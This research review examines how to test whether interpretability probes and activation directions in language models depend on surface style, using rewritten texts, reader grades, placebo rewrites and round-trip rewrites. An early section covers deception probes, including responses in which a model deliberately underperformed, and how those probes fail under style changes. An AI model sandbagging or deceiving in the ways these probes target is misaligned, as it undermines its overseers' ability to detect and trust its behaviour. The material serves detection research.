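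The verdict also depends on which direction is tested. For the same model, a difference-of-means direction stayed near chance, whereas the trained probe scored above 0.98. Across ten Gemma models, directions from separate contrast pairs had AUCs of 0.675 to 0.810 before the additions. The additions changed these by less than 0.03 on average, but individual changes ranged from -0.084 to +0.137. Nayan and colleagues also had a language model choose the best of three neutral paraphrases for each question, which is closer to an ordinary rewrite test. Those paraphrases significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of the 36 models, but the tables of probe results cover only the fixed additions.

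A template can also remove the concept altogether. *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, a LessWrong post, took responses in which a model had deliberately underperformed and replaced each one with a stock sentence that gave the same answer. The new sentence leaves out the reasoning that got the original response labeled deceptive. The post acknowledges that the test can therefore show whether a probe recovers the old labels, but not whether the new sentence is deceptive.

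### Probes that fail on new styles and then recover

Changing the whole style of a response is a much harder test than adding a phrase. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.998 on ordinary responses but collapsed under eight changes of style. For the largest model, the result was no better than chance, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also notes. When Kumar added several styles to the training data for two of the models, the new probes had average AUCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on styles left out of that data.

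Paper Notes' *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, a summary of the study, lists the styles as pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. It reports that the original probes had an average AUC of 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the 27-billion-parameter one. It describes no check on whether the styled responses were still honest or deceptive, and it doesn't specify whether a model restyled existing responses or wrote new ones.

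Some of these styles could easily change the concept. A sarcastic but honest speaker who is asked for the capital of Australia might say "Sydney, obviously" in a clearly sarcastic tone, which would be false but not deceptive. A lie in pirate talk may also come across as a joke. Formal academic prose is less likely to change the concept, so separate results for each style would be more informative than the average.

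Still, drift is unlikely to explain most of the collapse. By the formula for normal groups, halving the difference in concept strength would lower an AUC of 0.998 only to about 0.92. To lower it to chance, the styles would have to remove the whole difference between honest and deceptive responses. In that case no probe should have been able to separate the styled responses, but Kumar's new probes did so almost perfectly. Unless those probes relied on something else that differed between the groups, the styled responses must have kept much of the difference in honesty.

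One plausible candidate for such a difference is the instruction to lie, which Kumar used to produce the main set of deceptive responses. Paper Notes reports that 29 to 41 percent of the responses labelled deceptive may not have been real deception, because the models sometimes answered correctly anyway. The original probes still separated the two groups almost perfectly, which suggests that they detected the instruction more than the lie itself. The new probes may have done the same.

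This makes the surface-bound verdict stronger if the concept is having received an instruction to lie than if it is deception in the response. A change in the style of the response needn't affect whether the model was told to lie, so for that concept the collapse is good evidence that the original probes depended on style. For deception in the response, some of the apparent failures could be correct readings of responses that no longer deceived anyone. Kumar attributes the fragility to narrow training data, and the recovery on unseen styles supports that. Readers' judgements of the styled responses would show how much of the collapse, if any, came from drift.

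## Can ratings of the rewritten texts reveal drift?

Readers' grades can reveal drift because they measure the concept without using the direction under test. A researcher can use them to estimate the drift, which isn't possible from the projections alone. Automatic scores are cheaper, but the common ones detect changes in strength poorly. Readers' grades also contain errors, which can create a false surface effect even after a researcher adjusts for drift.

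### Collecting grades

In the email example, each reader would see one email at a time, in random order, and grade how angry it sounds from 0 to 10. The researcher wouldn't tell readers which emails were rewrites or show them the projections. Readers might still guess that a model wrote the stiffest complaints, so no reader should get both versions of the same email. But every reader should grade some originals and some rewrites. If separate groups graded the two sets, a difference in how harshly the groups grade would look like drift.

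In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model edit sentences that made scientific claims, either to make the claim stronger, for example by deleting "may", or to change only its wording or layout. Three annotators compared the two versions of each sentence without knowing which was the edit. On the edits meant to change strength, pairs of annotators agreed 89 percent of the time, so people can judge small changes in strength fairly consistently. The annotators judged that 54 of 55 changes of register had left the claim unchanged.

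The annotators caught a kind of drift that the researchers hadn't expected. Some edits were supposed to add only padding, but the model added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. For 67 percent of the 46 padded sentences in the first batch, most annotators thought the claim had changed. Revising the model's instructions three times didn't stop this. A program that rejected any sentence containing a phrase from a list lowered the rate to 11 percent.

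Human checks needn't be expensive. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, a 2026 study of rewordings in several languages, reports paying native speakers $125 to $200 to check 200 pairs of sentences, or about 60 cents to a dollar per pair. At that price, having each of 100 emails and its rewrite read five times would cost roughly $300 to $500. A rewrite test needs graded ratings, though, rather than the yes-or-no answers those checkers gave.

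If readers call an email angry at a grade of 4 or higher, their yes-or-no label changes when the grade falls from 4.5 to 3.5 but not when it falls by more, from 6 to 4.5. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) gives a similar example with toxicity scores, where a move from 0.30 to 0.36 changes the category and a move from 0.70 to 0.95 doesn't. Across many emails, the share labelled angry would probably fall as some dropped below 4, but the researcher couldn't convert that share into points of anger without knowing how the grades were distributed.

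In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022), a language model rewrote online comments to remove references to Islam, and annotators judged the results without knowing which method had produced each rewrite. They thought 96 percent of the model's rewrites deserved the same label as the original, toxic or not. They also graded similarity of meaning from 0 to 4, which revealed differences between rewrites that had kept the same label. When the minimum grade was 2, 62 percent of the rewrites met it and passed every other check. That share fell to 39 percent with a minimum of 3 and 14 percent with a minimum of 4.

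Typicality needs a separate question, such as "How good an example of an angry email is this?", and preferably separate readers, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. If typicality ratings rise while anger ratings stay the same, the rewriter may have added the stock phrases that direction C responds to.

### Similarity and entailment scores

Many researchers check rewrites without readers, by measuring the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven embedding models on film reviews. Pairs of sentences with the same sentiment scored only 0.003 to 0.064 higher on average than pairs with opposite sentiments. Linear probes could identify the sentiment from the embeddings with up to 91 percent accuracy, but in the four models for which Moghadasi reports the figure, sentiment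 accounted for only 2 to 7 percent of the variance, too little to affect the similarity score much.

These pairs mostly differed in content too, which could have hidden differences in sentiment. A rewrite shares its original's content, so lost anger might be easier to detect. But the similarity score can mislead even when the content is shared. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may" to "may very well" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. A rewrite test also changes the wording on purpose, which lowers the similarity even if the rewriter preserves all the anger.

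An entailment model classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If the researcher checks only whether the original implies the rewrite, a weakened rewrite can easily pass, because a furious customer is also a dissatisfied one. Also checking whether the rewrite implies the original, as Faghih and colleagues did, should catch this. But anger that is only in the tone may not affect what a text implies. For example, "The damn router is broken again" and "The router is broken again" imply each other.

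*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) reports both checks on texts whose emotion was deliberately weakened. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote 800 news texts with instructions to reduce emotional intensity and preserve all the facts. It wrote a neutral version of each text and another that added a sentence of background. A classifier then estimated the emotions in each version.

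| Measure | Original | Neutral | Neutral with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, fear and surprise combined | 0.482 | 0.419 | 0.389 |
| Similarity to the original | – | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Original implies the rewrite | – | 95.1% | 27.8% |
| Original contradicts the rewrite | – | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The average probability of anger changed most, falling from 0.34 to 0.24. A researcher would probably not have noticed this from the similarity and contradiction scores. Seeing that the originals implied 95 percent of the neutral rewrites and contradicted only 2 percent, the researcher would most likely accept them. The much lower rate of implication in the last column is due to the added background, not the lost emotion.

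The similarity scores didn't identify the worst-affected texts either. Their correlation with the reduction in emotion was −0.04 for the neutral versions and −0.05 for the others. Inoshita welcomes this result because it suggests that a rewriter can reduce emotion without losing meaning, but it also suggests that the scores wouldn't help a researcher find drift. However, a classifier measured the emotion, not people, and its errors would push the correlation toward zero. The classifier might also have responded to the calmer vocabulary more than readers would.

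### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is more suitable than a similarity score because a researcher can ask it about anger directly. But judges often miss small changes in strength. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on the edits their annotators had confirmed. They set each judge's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90 percent of the edits that changed only surface features.

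| Edit | Share of edits that changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Adding an intensifier such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing the conditions of a result | 37.9% |
| Surface changes only | 5.5% |

The best of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected half of the changes in strength, and the worst detected 9 percent. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, and the strength of a scientific claim differs from the strength of an emotion, so a leading model might do much better on angry emails. Even a judge that misses most individual changes could detect a shift in the average over hundreds of emails, though it would probably understate the shift.

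Other errors would affect the size of the measured drift. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges gave lower grades than human raters, and lists a reluctance to give top marks as one possible reason. A judge that never graded an email above 7 would miss a fall from 9 to 7. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) points out that average agreement with people can hide instability on individual texts, so such agreement isn't enough to rule out these problems. Before using a judge, a researcher should compare its change scores with readers' on a sample of the same rewrites.

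The judge may also miss the same drift as the rewriter. If a rewriter treats "I am dissatisfied" as an adequate formal version of "I am furious", a judge from the same family might agree. There is no direct evidence about rewriter-judge pairs, but there is plenty that models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

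Choosing a judge from another company may therefore not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors correlated when they chose the better of two responses. On one benchmark, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one it was only 0.07. They use a standard formula to estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

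effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

In a panel of ten judges (five open models with two prompts each), the correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but the majority vote was most accurate with only the three strongest judges.

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened paraphrases with a model from the same family as the rewriter. The paper tested whether a system that extracts access rules from documents depends on how the rules are worded. DeepSeek-Chat paraphrased 40 sentences from each of three collections, and DeepSeek-Reasoner discarded 4, 2 and 4 of the paraphrases because the meaning had changed. Pass-or-fail screening suits access rules better than it suits anger, since a rule either still permits an action or doesn't. But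 ten rejections out of 120 don't show that the other 110 paraphrases were faithful. When a single model extracted the rules, its accuracy fell by 14 to 19 percentage points on the paraphrases, even after the researchers stopped counting harmless wording differences as errors. Any drift that DeepSeek-Reasoner missed would account for part of that fall.

### Adjusting for drift

Once readers have graded both versions of every email, the researcher can estimate how much of the change in projection comes from drift. This takes a regression, which fits a straight line across the emails:

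change in projection = intercept + slope × change in rated anger

The slope estimates b from the additive model. The intercept is the expected change for an email whose anger stayed the same. If the rewriter made the same surface change to every email, the intercept estimates the effect of that change.

When weakening lowered the angry emails' average anger by 1.5 points, the average projection fell by 3 on direction A and by 6 on direction B. Suppose the loss was larger in some emails than in others. If the grades contain no errors, the slope is 2 for both. The fitted line always passes through the averages, so the intercepts are:

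A: −3 − (2 × −1.5) = 0

B: −6 − (2 × −1.5) = −3

The regression correctly estimates a surface effect of zero for A and −3 for B. The slope can be estimated only if drift varies between emails, so the method would fail if every email lost exactly 1.5 points. If few emails kept all their anger, the intercept is an extrapolation and will be wrong if the relationship isn't linear. The intercept also includes the effect of any rewriter signature, which can't be separated from the effect of register using grades of anger.

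Typicality can go into the regression as a second predictor. Without it, added stock phrases would make direction C appear to respond to register.

### When the grades are noisy

Readers disagree, and the same reader might grade an email 5 one day and 6 the next. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences rather than error. Change scores, the rewrite's grade minus the original's, are often much less reliable than the grades themselves. Suppose the grades of the originals and the rewrites each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, and the two sets correlate at 0.5. The variance of the change is 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.5) = 1. Error in each set adds 0.2 to that variance, 0.4 in total, so the reliability of the change is 0.6.

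These errors spread out the measured changes in anger but don't affect the projections, so the fitted line is flatter. With a reliability of 0.6, the slope shrinks from 2 to 1.2. The intercept for direction A becomes −3 − (1.2 × −1.5) = −1.2 instead of 0, which falsely suggests a surface effect. The intercept for B becomes −4.2 instead of −3.

If the rewriter had instead added 1.5 points of anger, A's intercept would be +1.2 and B's would be −1.8, which understates B's dependence on register. The size of the error is b × (1 − reliability) × average drift, so it is zero only when the researcher least needs to adjust, because the average drift is zero.

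Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the same problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings, which are correlated because both rise in hot weather. In simulated data for 120 days, the correlation was 0.49. It fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature, but only to 0.33 after controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings left a false but statistically significant link in 92 percent of runs.

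More data makes this worse. A researcher might dismiss an intercept of −1.2 as chance with 50 emails, but with 5,000 it would still be about −1.2 and would look far more certain.

More readers do help, if their errors are independent. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability with k times as many readers, where r is the current reliability:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling the number of readers would raise the reliability of the change scores from 0.6 to 0.75 and shrink A's false effect from −1.2 to −0.75. Shrinking the effect to −0.3 would take six times the original number of readers. Adding language-model judges would help less than the formula predicts, because their errors are correlated.

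An errors-in-variables model can also correct the slope for unreliability. The simplest version divides the slope by the reliability, so a slope of 1.2 and a reliability of 0.6 give a corrected slope of 2, and A's intercept returns to 0. To estimate the reliability, the researcher can split the readers into two random groups and correlate the groups' change scores. This correlation estimates the reliability of half the panel, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of the whole panel. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the errors and the effects together.

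The correction makes the estimates less certain, so it requires more data. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, a study needed about 80 observations to detect a moderate effect when it measured the confounding variable perfectly, but about 1,200 when the measurement's reliability was 0.4.

If the researcher doesn't know the reliability, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values. In the example, the uncorrected slope is 1.2 and the results are:

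| Assumed reliability | Corrected slope | Surface effect on A | Surface effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −4.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −3.75 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | +0.6 | −2.4 |

The conclusion about B is fairly secure, because its surface effect would vanish only if the reliability were as low as 0.3. The evidence against A is weak, since even the sign of its effect depends on the assumed reliability.

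None of these remedies corrects a bias that all the readers share. Suppose every reader grades formal emails 1.5 points too low because formal language sounds calm. The average measured drift is then −3 instead of −1.5. Even with a slope of exactly 2, A's intercept becomes +3 and B's becomes 0, so the researcher would reject A, the good direction, and accept B, which depends on register. Adding more readers with the same bias would make this result look more reliable.

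### Dropping the texts that drifted

Discarding the rewrites that drifted may leave an unusual set of texts, because those that a rewriter handles faithfully may not be typical. Fryer and colleagues found this with a crude method that deleted words referring to Islam. It worked on a third of the comments, and those were mostly the easy ones. Replacing the words with Christian equivalents succeeded on 98.5 percent of that third, compared with 84.5 percent of all the comments.

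In the email example, the discarded texts could be the ones that matter most. Suppose a direction E responds only to swear words, and half the angry emails contain them. Formal rewrites remove the swearing, readers rate those emails as less angry, and the researcher discards them. The remaining emails never contained swearing, so E's readings don't change and the researcher wrongly concludes that E is invariant. Regression on the full set might not reveal the error either, because the emails that lost their swearing are also the ones that lost anger, but the researcher would at least see that E's average reading fell.

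Discarding texts doesn't avoid the problem of noisy grades either. Suppose the researcher keeps only the emails whose rated anger didn't change. Some of them did lose anger, but grading errors hid the loss. With an average drift of −1.5 and a reliability of 0.6, the best estimate of their true change is −1.5 + (0.6 × 1.5) = −0.6 points. Direction A's projections for these emails would therefore fall by 1.2 on average, the same false surface effect that the uncorrected regression gave.

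## Can further rewrites separate drift from surface dependence?

Further rewrites can separate drift from surface dependence if the rewriter weakens the anger whenever it rewords an email, but not if the weakening comes from making the email formal, because every formal version is then less angry. Extra rewrites are still worth making because they take little effort and don't depend on noisy grades.

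### Placebo rewrites

In a placebo rewrite, the same rewriter rewords the text but keeps the surface feature under test. In the email example, the rewriter gets two separate requests for each original, one for a formal version and one for a reworded version that stays informal. Suppose any rewording lowers the average anger from 6 to 4.5.

| Version | Anger | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|---|
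| Original, informal | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| Placebo, informal | 4.5 | 9 | 12 |
| Formal rewrite | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Formal minus placebo | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Comparing the formal rewrites with the placebos instead of the originals gives the right answer for both directions. This comparison also removes any rewriter signature that raises or lowers both versions equally.

But formality itself may weaken the anger. If the placebos keep all 6 points of anger and only the formal versions drop to 4.5, the formal-minus-placebo difference on A is −3, the same false result as before. If the placebos lose half a point, the false effect shrinks only to −2. This is a serious limitation for anger, because some weakening may be unavoidable in a formal email.

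A bad placebo can also create an error. Suppose the formal rewrites are faithful, but the rewriter takes "keep it casual" to mean "keep it friendly" and lowers the placebos' anger to 4.5. Formal minus placebo is then +3 on A and 0 on B, so the researcher rejects the good direction and accepts the bad one.

*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of language-model judges, divides the effect of an imperfect rewrite into the intended surface change, accidental change in the target, other unintended changes, and noise. A placebo rewrite removes both kinds of unintended change only to the extent that the two rewrites share them.

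### How much should a placebo change?

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used paraphrases as a control in tests of bias. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1 percent when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The difference was not statistically significant, so the swap gave no evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

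Paraphrases that reword more of the text can change more of a model's answers. On two questions about patients' care, a small Llama model changed 5 or 6 percent of its answers when paraphrases altered 5 percent of the tokens, and 13 or 14 percent when they altered 60 percent. Yang and colleagues therefore match each paraphrase to the edit being tested by the share of tokens changed. A formal rewrite may change nearly every word of an angry email, so a placebo that swaps a few synonyms would be too mild.

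They acknowledge that their paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. Such drift makes their test conservative, because it raises the rate of changed answers that the gender swap has to exceed. Subtracting average projections has no such safeguard, as the overly friendly placebos show.

Still, averaging the changes in a model's scores can reveal effects that counting changed answers would miss. In another of their experiments, Qwen3-32B judged whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the subject female consistently moved the model's scores toward "nurse".

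### Placebos and reference directions on real probes

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used placebos to test probes in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Some probes detected negative sentiment in Amazon reviews. In their training data, first-person wording went with negative reviews 90 percent of the time, although the two are almost unrelated in ordinary reviews. A language model then added or removed only the first-person wording in new reviews, for example changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

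These edits typically moved the probes' readings by 12 to 17 percent of the gap between negative and positive reviews. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved readings by 1 to 6 percent across all of Klein's datasets.

Klein also trained probes on reviews in which first-person wording and sentiment were unrelated. The same edits moved those probes 11 to 16 percentage points less. If the edits had changed the sentiment, they should have moved both sets of probes, so the difference is strong evidence of surface dependence.

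The same comparison would work in the email example. If weakened formal rewrites lower A by 3 and B by 6, the difference of −3 is B's dependence on register, because both directions lost the same amount to drift. This holds only if the two directions respond equally to anger or the researcher corrects for the difference, as Klein does by dividing each change by the probe's gap between the two classes. The reference direction, A, also has to be independent of register. If it isn't, the researcher learns only that B depends on register more than A does.

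Klein's results for negation suggest that drift can hide surface dependence. Probes trained on reviews where negation was correlated with negative sentiment looked fairly robust, typically shifting by 5 or 6 percent. But the same edits shifted the probes trained on unrelated features in the opposite direction, so the two sets differed by 9 to 11 points. Klein suggests that removing a negation, as in changing "not good" to "bad", can make the opinion stronger. If so, drift hid roughly half of the dependence on negation.

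The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Two language models judged that 12 to 22 percent of the accepted negation edits changed the opinion, its intensity or a fact, or broke the text. But they found these problems mostly in edits that added a negation, while the reversed readings came mostly from edits that removed one.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed another correction for imperfect rewrites. They studied reward models, which score a language model's responses, often to guide its training. To measure how an attribute affects the score, they have a rewriter change the attribute and then change it back. They compare the two rewritten texts and ignore the original's score. For a text that starts without the attribute:

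effect = score of the rewrite − score of the rewrite of the rewrite

For a text that starts with the attribute, they reverse the subtraction. They then average over all the texts.

Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. First, the properties that the rewriter changes by accident follow the same distribution after any rewrite, whether it added or removed the attribute. Second, effects add, so the accidental changes raise or lower the score by the same amount with or without the attribute. They present these as conditions under which the method works, not as facts about real rewriters.

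One test of the method used an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. Only the reviews that did had typos added to them. GPT-4o changed the openings as instructed, but it also corrected the typos. In one example, the original scored −7.6, the rewrite −5.6 and the rewrite of the rewrite −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero.

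Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. But this test favours double rewriting, because a rewriter can correct a typo only once. It doesn't show what happens if every rewrite removes a little more.

They also measured the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier, expecting almost none. Both methods gave estimates close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate shifted as they strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60, so a round trip for a few hundred emails would cost almost nothing.

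### Round trips for an activation direction

Reber and colleagues did not apply their method to activation directions, and it appears that no one has published such a test. The version below is derived from the additive model. In this version, the rewriter changes register on purpose and may change anger by accident. It makes an informal email formal and then, in a separate request, makes the result informal again.

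The original and the round-trip email now have the same register, so a gap between their projections signals drift or a rewriter signature. It could also mean that the rewriter didn't restore all the informality, which readers can check. The formal version provides two estimates of the effect of formality:

outward contrast = formal rewrite − original

return contrast = formal rewrite − round trip

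The return contrast is the one that Reber and colleagues use. Which estimate is right depends on how the drift builds up.

| Case | Original | Formal | Round trip | Outward | Return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, anger falls once | 12 | 9 | 9 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| A, anger falls twice | 12 | 9 | 6 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| B, anger falls once | 15 | 9 | 12 | −6 | −3 | −4.5 |
| B, anger falls twice | 15 | 9 | 9 | −6 | 0 | −3 |

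If the first rewrite lowers anger from 6 to 4.5 and the second leaves it there, the return contrast is correct, at 0 for A and −3 for B. This case matches the typo experiment and satisfies both of Reber and colleagues' assumptions. If each rewrite removes 1.5 points, the round-trip email has less anger than the formal one, which breaks their assumption about unintended changes. The return contrast is then wrong for both directions and would lead to an invariance verdict on B. In this case, the average of the two contrasts is correct, because drift shifts them by the same amount in opposite directions.

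A rewriter signature usually behaves like drift that happens once, because both rewritten versions have it. The return contrast therefore cancels it, and the average keeps half of it.

Another way to cancel steady drift is to include some emails that were originally formal. If their average anger is also 6 and each rewrite lowers it by 1.5 points, their projections on A are 12, 9 and 6 as they go from formal to informal and back. Comparing the two rewrites gives −3 for the effect of formality, compared with +3 for the emails that started informal. The errors cancel if there are equal numbers of each.

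If all the originals are informal, it can help to have the rewriter make the round-trip emails formal again and then compare the two formal versions. Both read 9 on direction A if anger falls only once, but they read 9 and 3 if it falls by 1.5 points in every rewrite.

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* finds that repeated paraphrases settle into recurring versions, which suggests that drift may fade gradually. Suppose each rewrite removes half as much anger as the one before, and direction A's readings are 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.75. The two informal versions differ by 4.5 and the two formal ones by 2.25, so drift halves with each rewrite. The 4.5 must therefore consist of 3 from the first rewrite and 1.5 from the second. Drift explains the whole outward contrast of −3, and none of it comes from register. This calculation assumes that drift shrinks by a constant factor, which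 researchers would have to check with more rewrites.

### When the way back restores the anger

None of these calculations works if drift depends on whether the rewrite makes a text formal or informal. Suppose making an email formal removes 1.5 points of anger and making it informal puts them back, perhaps because the rewriter adds "damn" and a few exclamation marks. Direction A then reads 12 on the original, 9 on the formal version and 12 on the round-trip email. Both contrasts are −3, and the original and round-trip readings match, so the researcher sees no sign of drift.

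Direction B's readings are 15, 12 and 15 when every rewrite is faithful. Apart from the starting level, this matches the other direction's pattern, and further round trips would only repeat it. The placebo also fails in this case, where formality itself causes the weakening. Readers could tell the two directions apart by grading the formal emails, but they would miss the problem if they compared only the originals with the round trips.

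One of Reber and colleagues' examples shows how a rewriter may add something when it restores an attribute. They had GPT-4o make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again. The original asked whether the clothes should be the same size or perfectly square, and the final version had "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". This wasn't drift in their test, because the instruction was to change the sentiment. But if a rewriter told to restore informality did the same, it could add anger that the original lacked.

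### Changing the anger in known steps

A researcher can also change the concept on purpose while holding the surface fixed, which estimates b, the response to each point of anger. Sofroniew and colleagues' Tylenol prompts do this by changing only the dose. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated their work on Llama 3.1 8B and also found that emotion readings change with numbers like the dose.

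For anger, the template might be "This is the {number} time you have lost my parcel", with "second", "fourth" and "ninth" in the gap. Suppose readers rate the anger of the three versions 3, 5 and 8 on average, and direction A's readings are 6, 10 and 16. The readings rise 10 units over 5 points of anger, so b = 2. The researcher can use this value, instead of the slope from the regression on rated changes, to subtract the drift that readers find in the formal rewrites.

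Noisy grades affect this estimate much less than they flatten the regression's slope. The researcher now sets the steps and compares averages over many readers and templates, so random errors mostly cancel. But a shared bias against formal language among readers would still distort the measured drift.

The estimate of b also has to apply to the kind of anger the rewriter removed. Losing a ninth parcel implies anger through the facts, while a formal rewrite mostly changes the tone. A direction might respond strongly to facts and weakly to tone, or the reverse. It would therefore be better to also include steps that change tone, such as "annoyed", "angry" and "furious", in both registers.

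Graded edits can also show whether a direction responds to anything at all, which invariance tests can't do because a direction that responds to nothing passes them all. Chen and colleagues compare this to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They prove that a language-model judge can score high for ignoring irrelevant changes and still miss relevant ones arbitrarily badly. Their simple proof also applies to directions.

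Conversely, a direction's strong response to the concept is a poor guide to its response to other things. In Klein's restaurant-review experiment, probes for sentiment about service shifted by 84 to 119 percent of the gap between the classes when people rewrote that part of a review. The same probes shifted by −10 to 89 percent when people rewrote only the part about food.

### Crossing anger with register

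A crossed design includes every combination of anger and register. Direction D responds half as strongly to anger in formal emails as in informal ones. With faithful texts and average anger of 6 and 3, the three directions would give the following readings.

| Emails | Direction A | Direction B | Direction D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, informal | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Calm, informal | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Angry, formal | 12 | 12 | 6 |
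| Calm, formal | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Formality lowers B by 3 for both angry and calm emails, but it lowers D by 6 for angry emails and by 3 for calm ones, so the design can distinguish these two kinds of dependence.

The design can also reveal B's response to informality through the AUC, which stayed at 0.92 when both groups were faithfully rewritten. The researcher compares angry formal emails with calm informal ones. Informality raises the calm emails' scores on B, which narrows the gap between the groups. With a standard deviation of 3, the AUC is still 0.92 on A but drops to 0.76 on B.

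Klein used this kind of comparison, with gender in place of register, to choose between probes that distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses'. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate probe shifted by 22 percent of the class gap when a model swapped the subject's gender. The probe that did best on female surgeons and male nurses shifted by 13 percent, and its AUC was about 0.001 lower. Klein warns that the score on female surgeons and male nurses is only a stress test. A direction that responded to formality and ignored anger would perfectly separate angry formal emails from calm informal ones.

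Drift can still produce a false verdict in a crossed design if a rewriter fills the cells. If the angry formal emails have only 4.5 points of anger, they score 9 on A, and the gap between angry and calm formal emails shrinks to 3, just as it does on D. Devbunova's crossed dataset has the same weakness, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote only some of the cells.

The researcher could avoid rewrite drift by collecting existing formal and informal emails that readers grade as equally angry. But the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, angry formal emails might come mostly from lawyers or concern larger sums of money.

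Some evidence suggests that such comparisons predict the effect of edits. For the restaurant reviews, Klein calculated how activations differ between reviews with good and bad food when the service is equally good. The overlap of that difference with the probe's direction predicted the effect of food edits to within 11 percent of the class gap on average. These were difference-of-means probes trained on data with no correlation between food and service, so other directions may be less predictable.

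### Human-written rewrites

Having people rewrite some of the emails shows whether a result depends on the rewriter. The best model for this is *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), the set of restaurant reviews that Klein used. Abraham and colleagues asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of a real review, such as the food, and keep everything else the same. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes a review with terrible lobster but the same decor and waiter. From 2,299 original reviews, they built a collection of 15,089 texts.

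Five crowdworkers labelled each text's sentiment about each aspect, and the majority label matched the goal for 99 percent of the edits. Five also gave each review an overall rating, so a model's response to an edit can be compared with readers' responses. Changing the sentiment about food from negative to positive raised readers' ratings by 1.84 stars and a BERT classifier's by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, which suggests that the classifier gave service too much weight.

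Researchers soon used CEBaB to study activations as well. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) added a prompt to the end of each review and took the language model's activation at the last token.

For a rewrite test, people would instead make the emails formal and keep the anger. Suppose direction A falls by 3 on a model's rewrites but doesn't change on people's rewrites of the same emails. The model's rewrites have then probably drifted or carry a signature. If direction A falls by 3 on both sets, a signature is unlikely, but drift is still possible because people may also soften a complaint when they make it formal. Readers should therefore grade both sets, and the researcher should make sure the human writers don't use a language model.

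Human edits aren't automatically faithful. The 99 percent figure shows only that crowdworkers made the intended change, and they may have changed other things too. Klein had two language models check 210 edits to the description of the food that had left the service label unchanged. Both models accepted only 41 percent of them, compared with 93 percent of the machine-made gender swaps.

The 41 percent figure may be too low, because changing what a review says about food is harder than swapping pronouns and the two judges often disagreed. But CEBaB labels each aspect only as positive, negative or unknown, which is too coarse to show whether a complaint about the waiter became milder.

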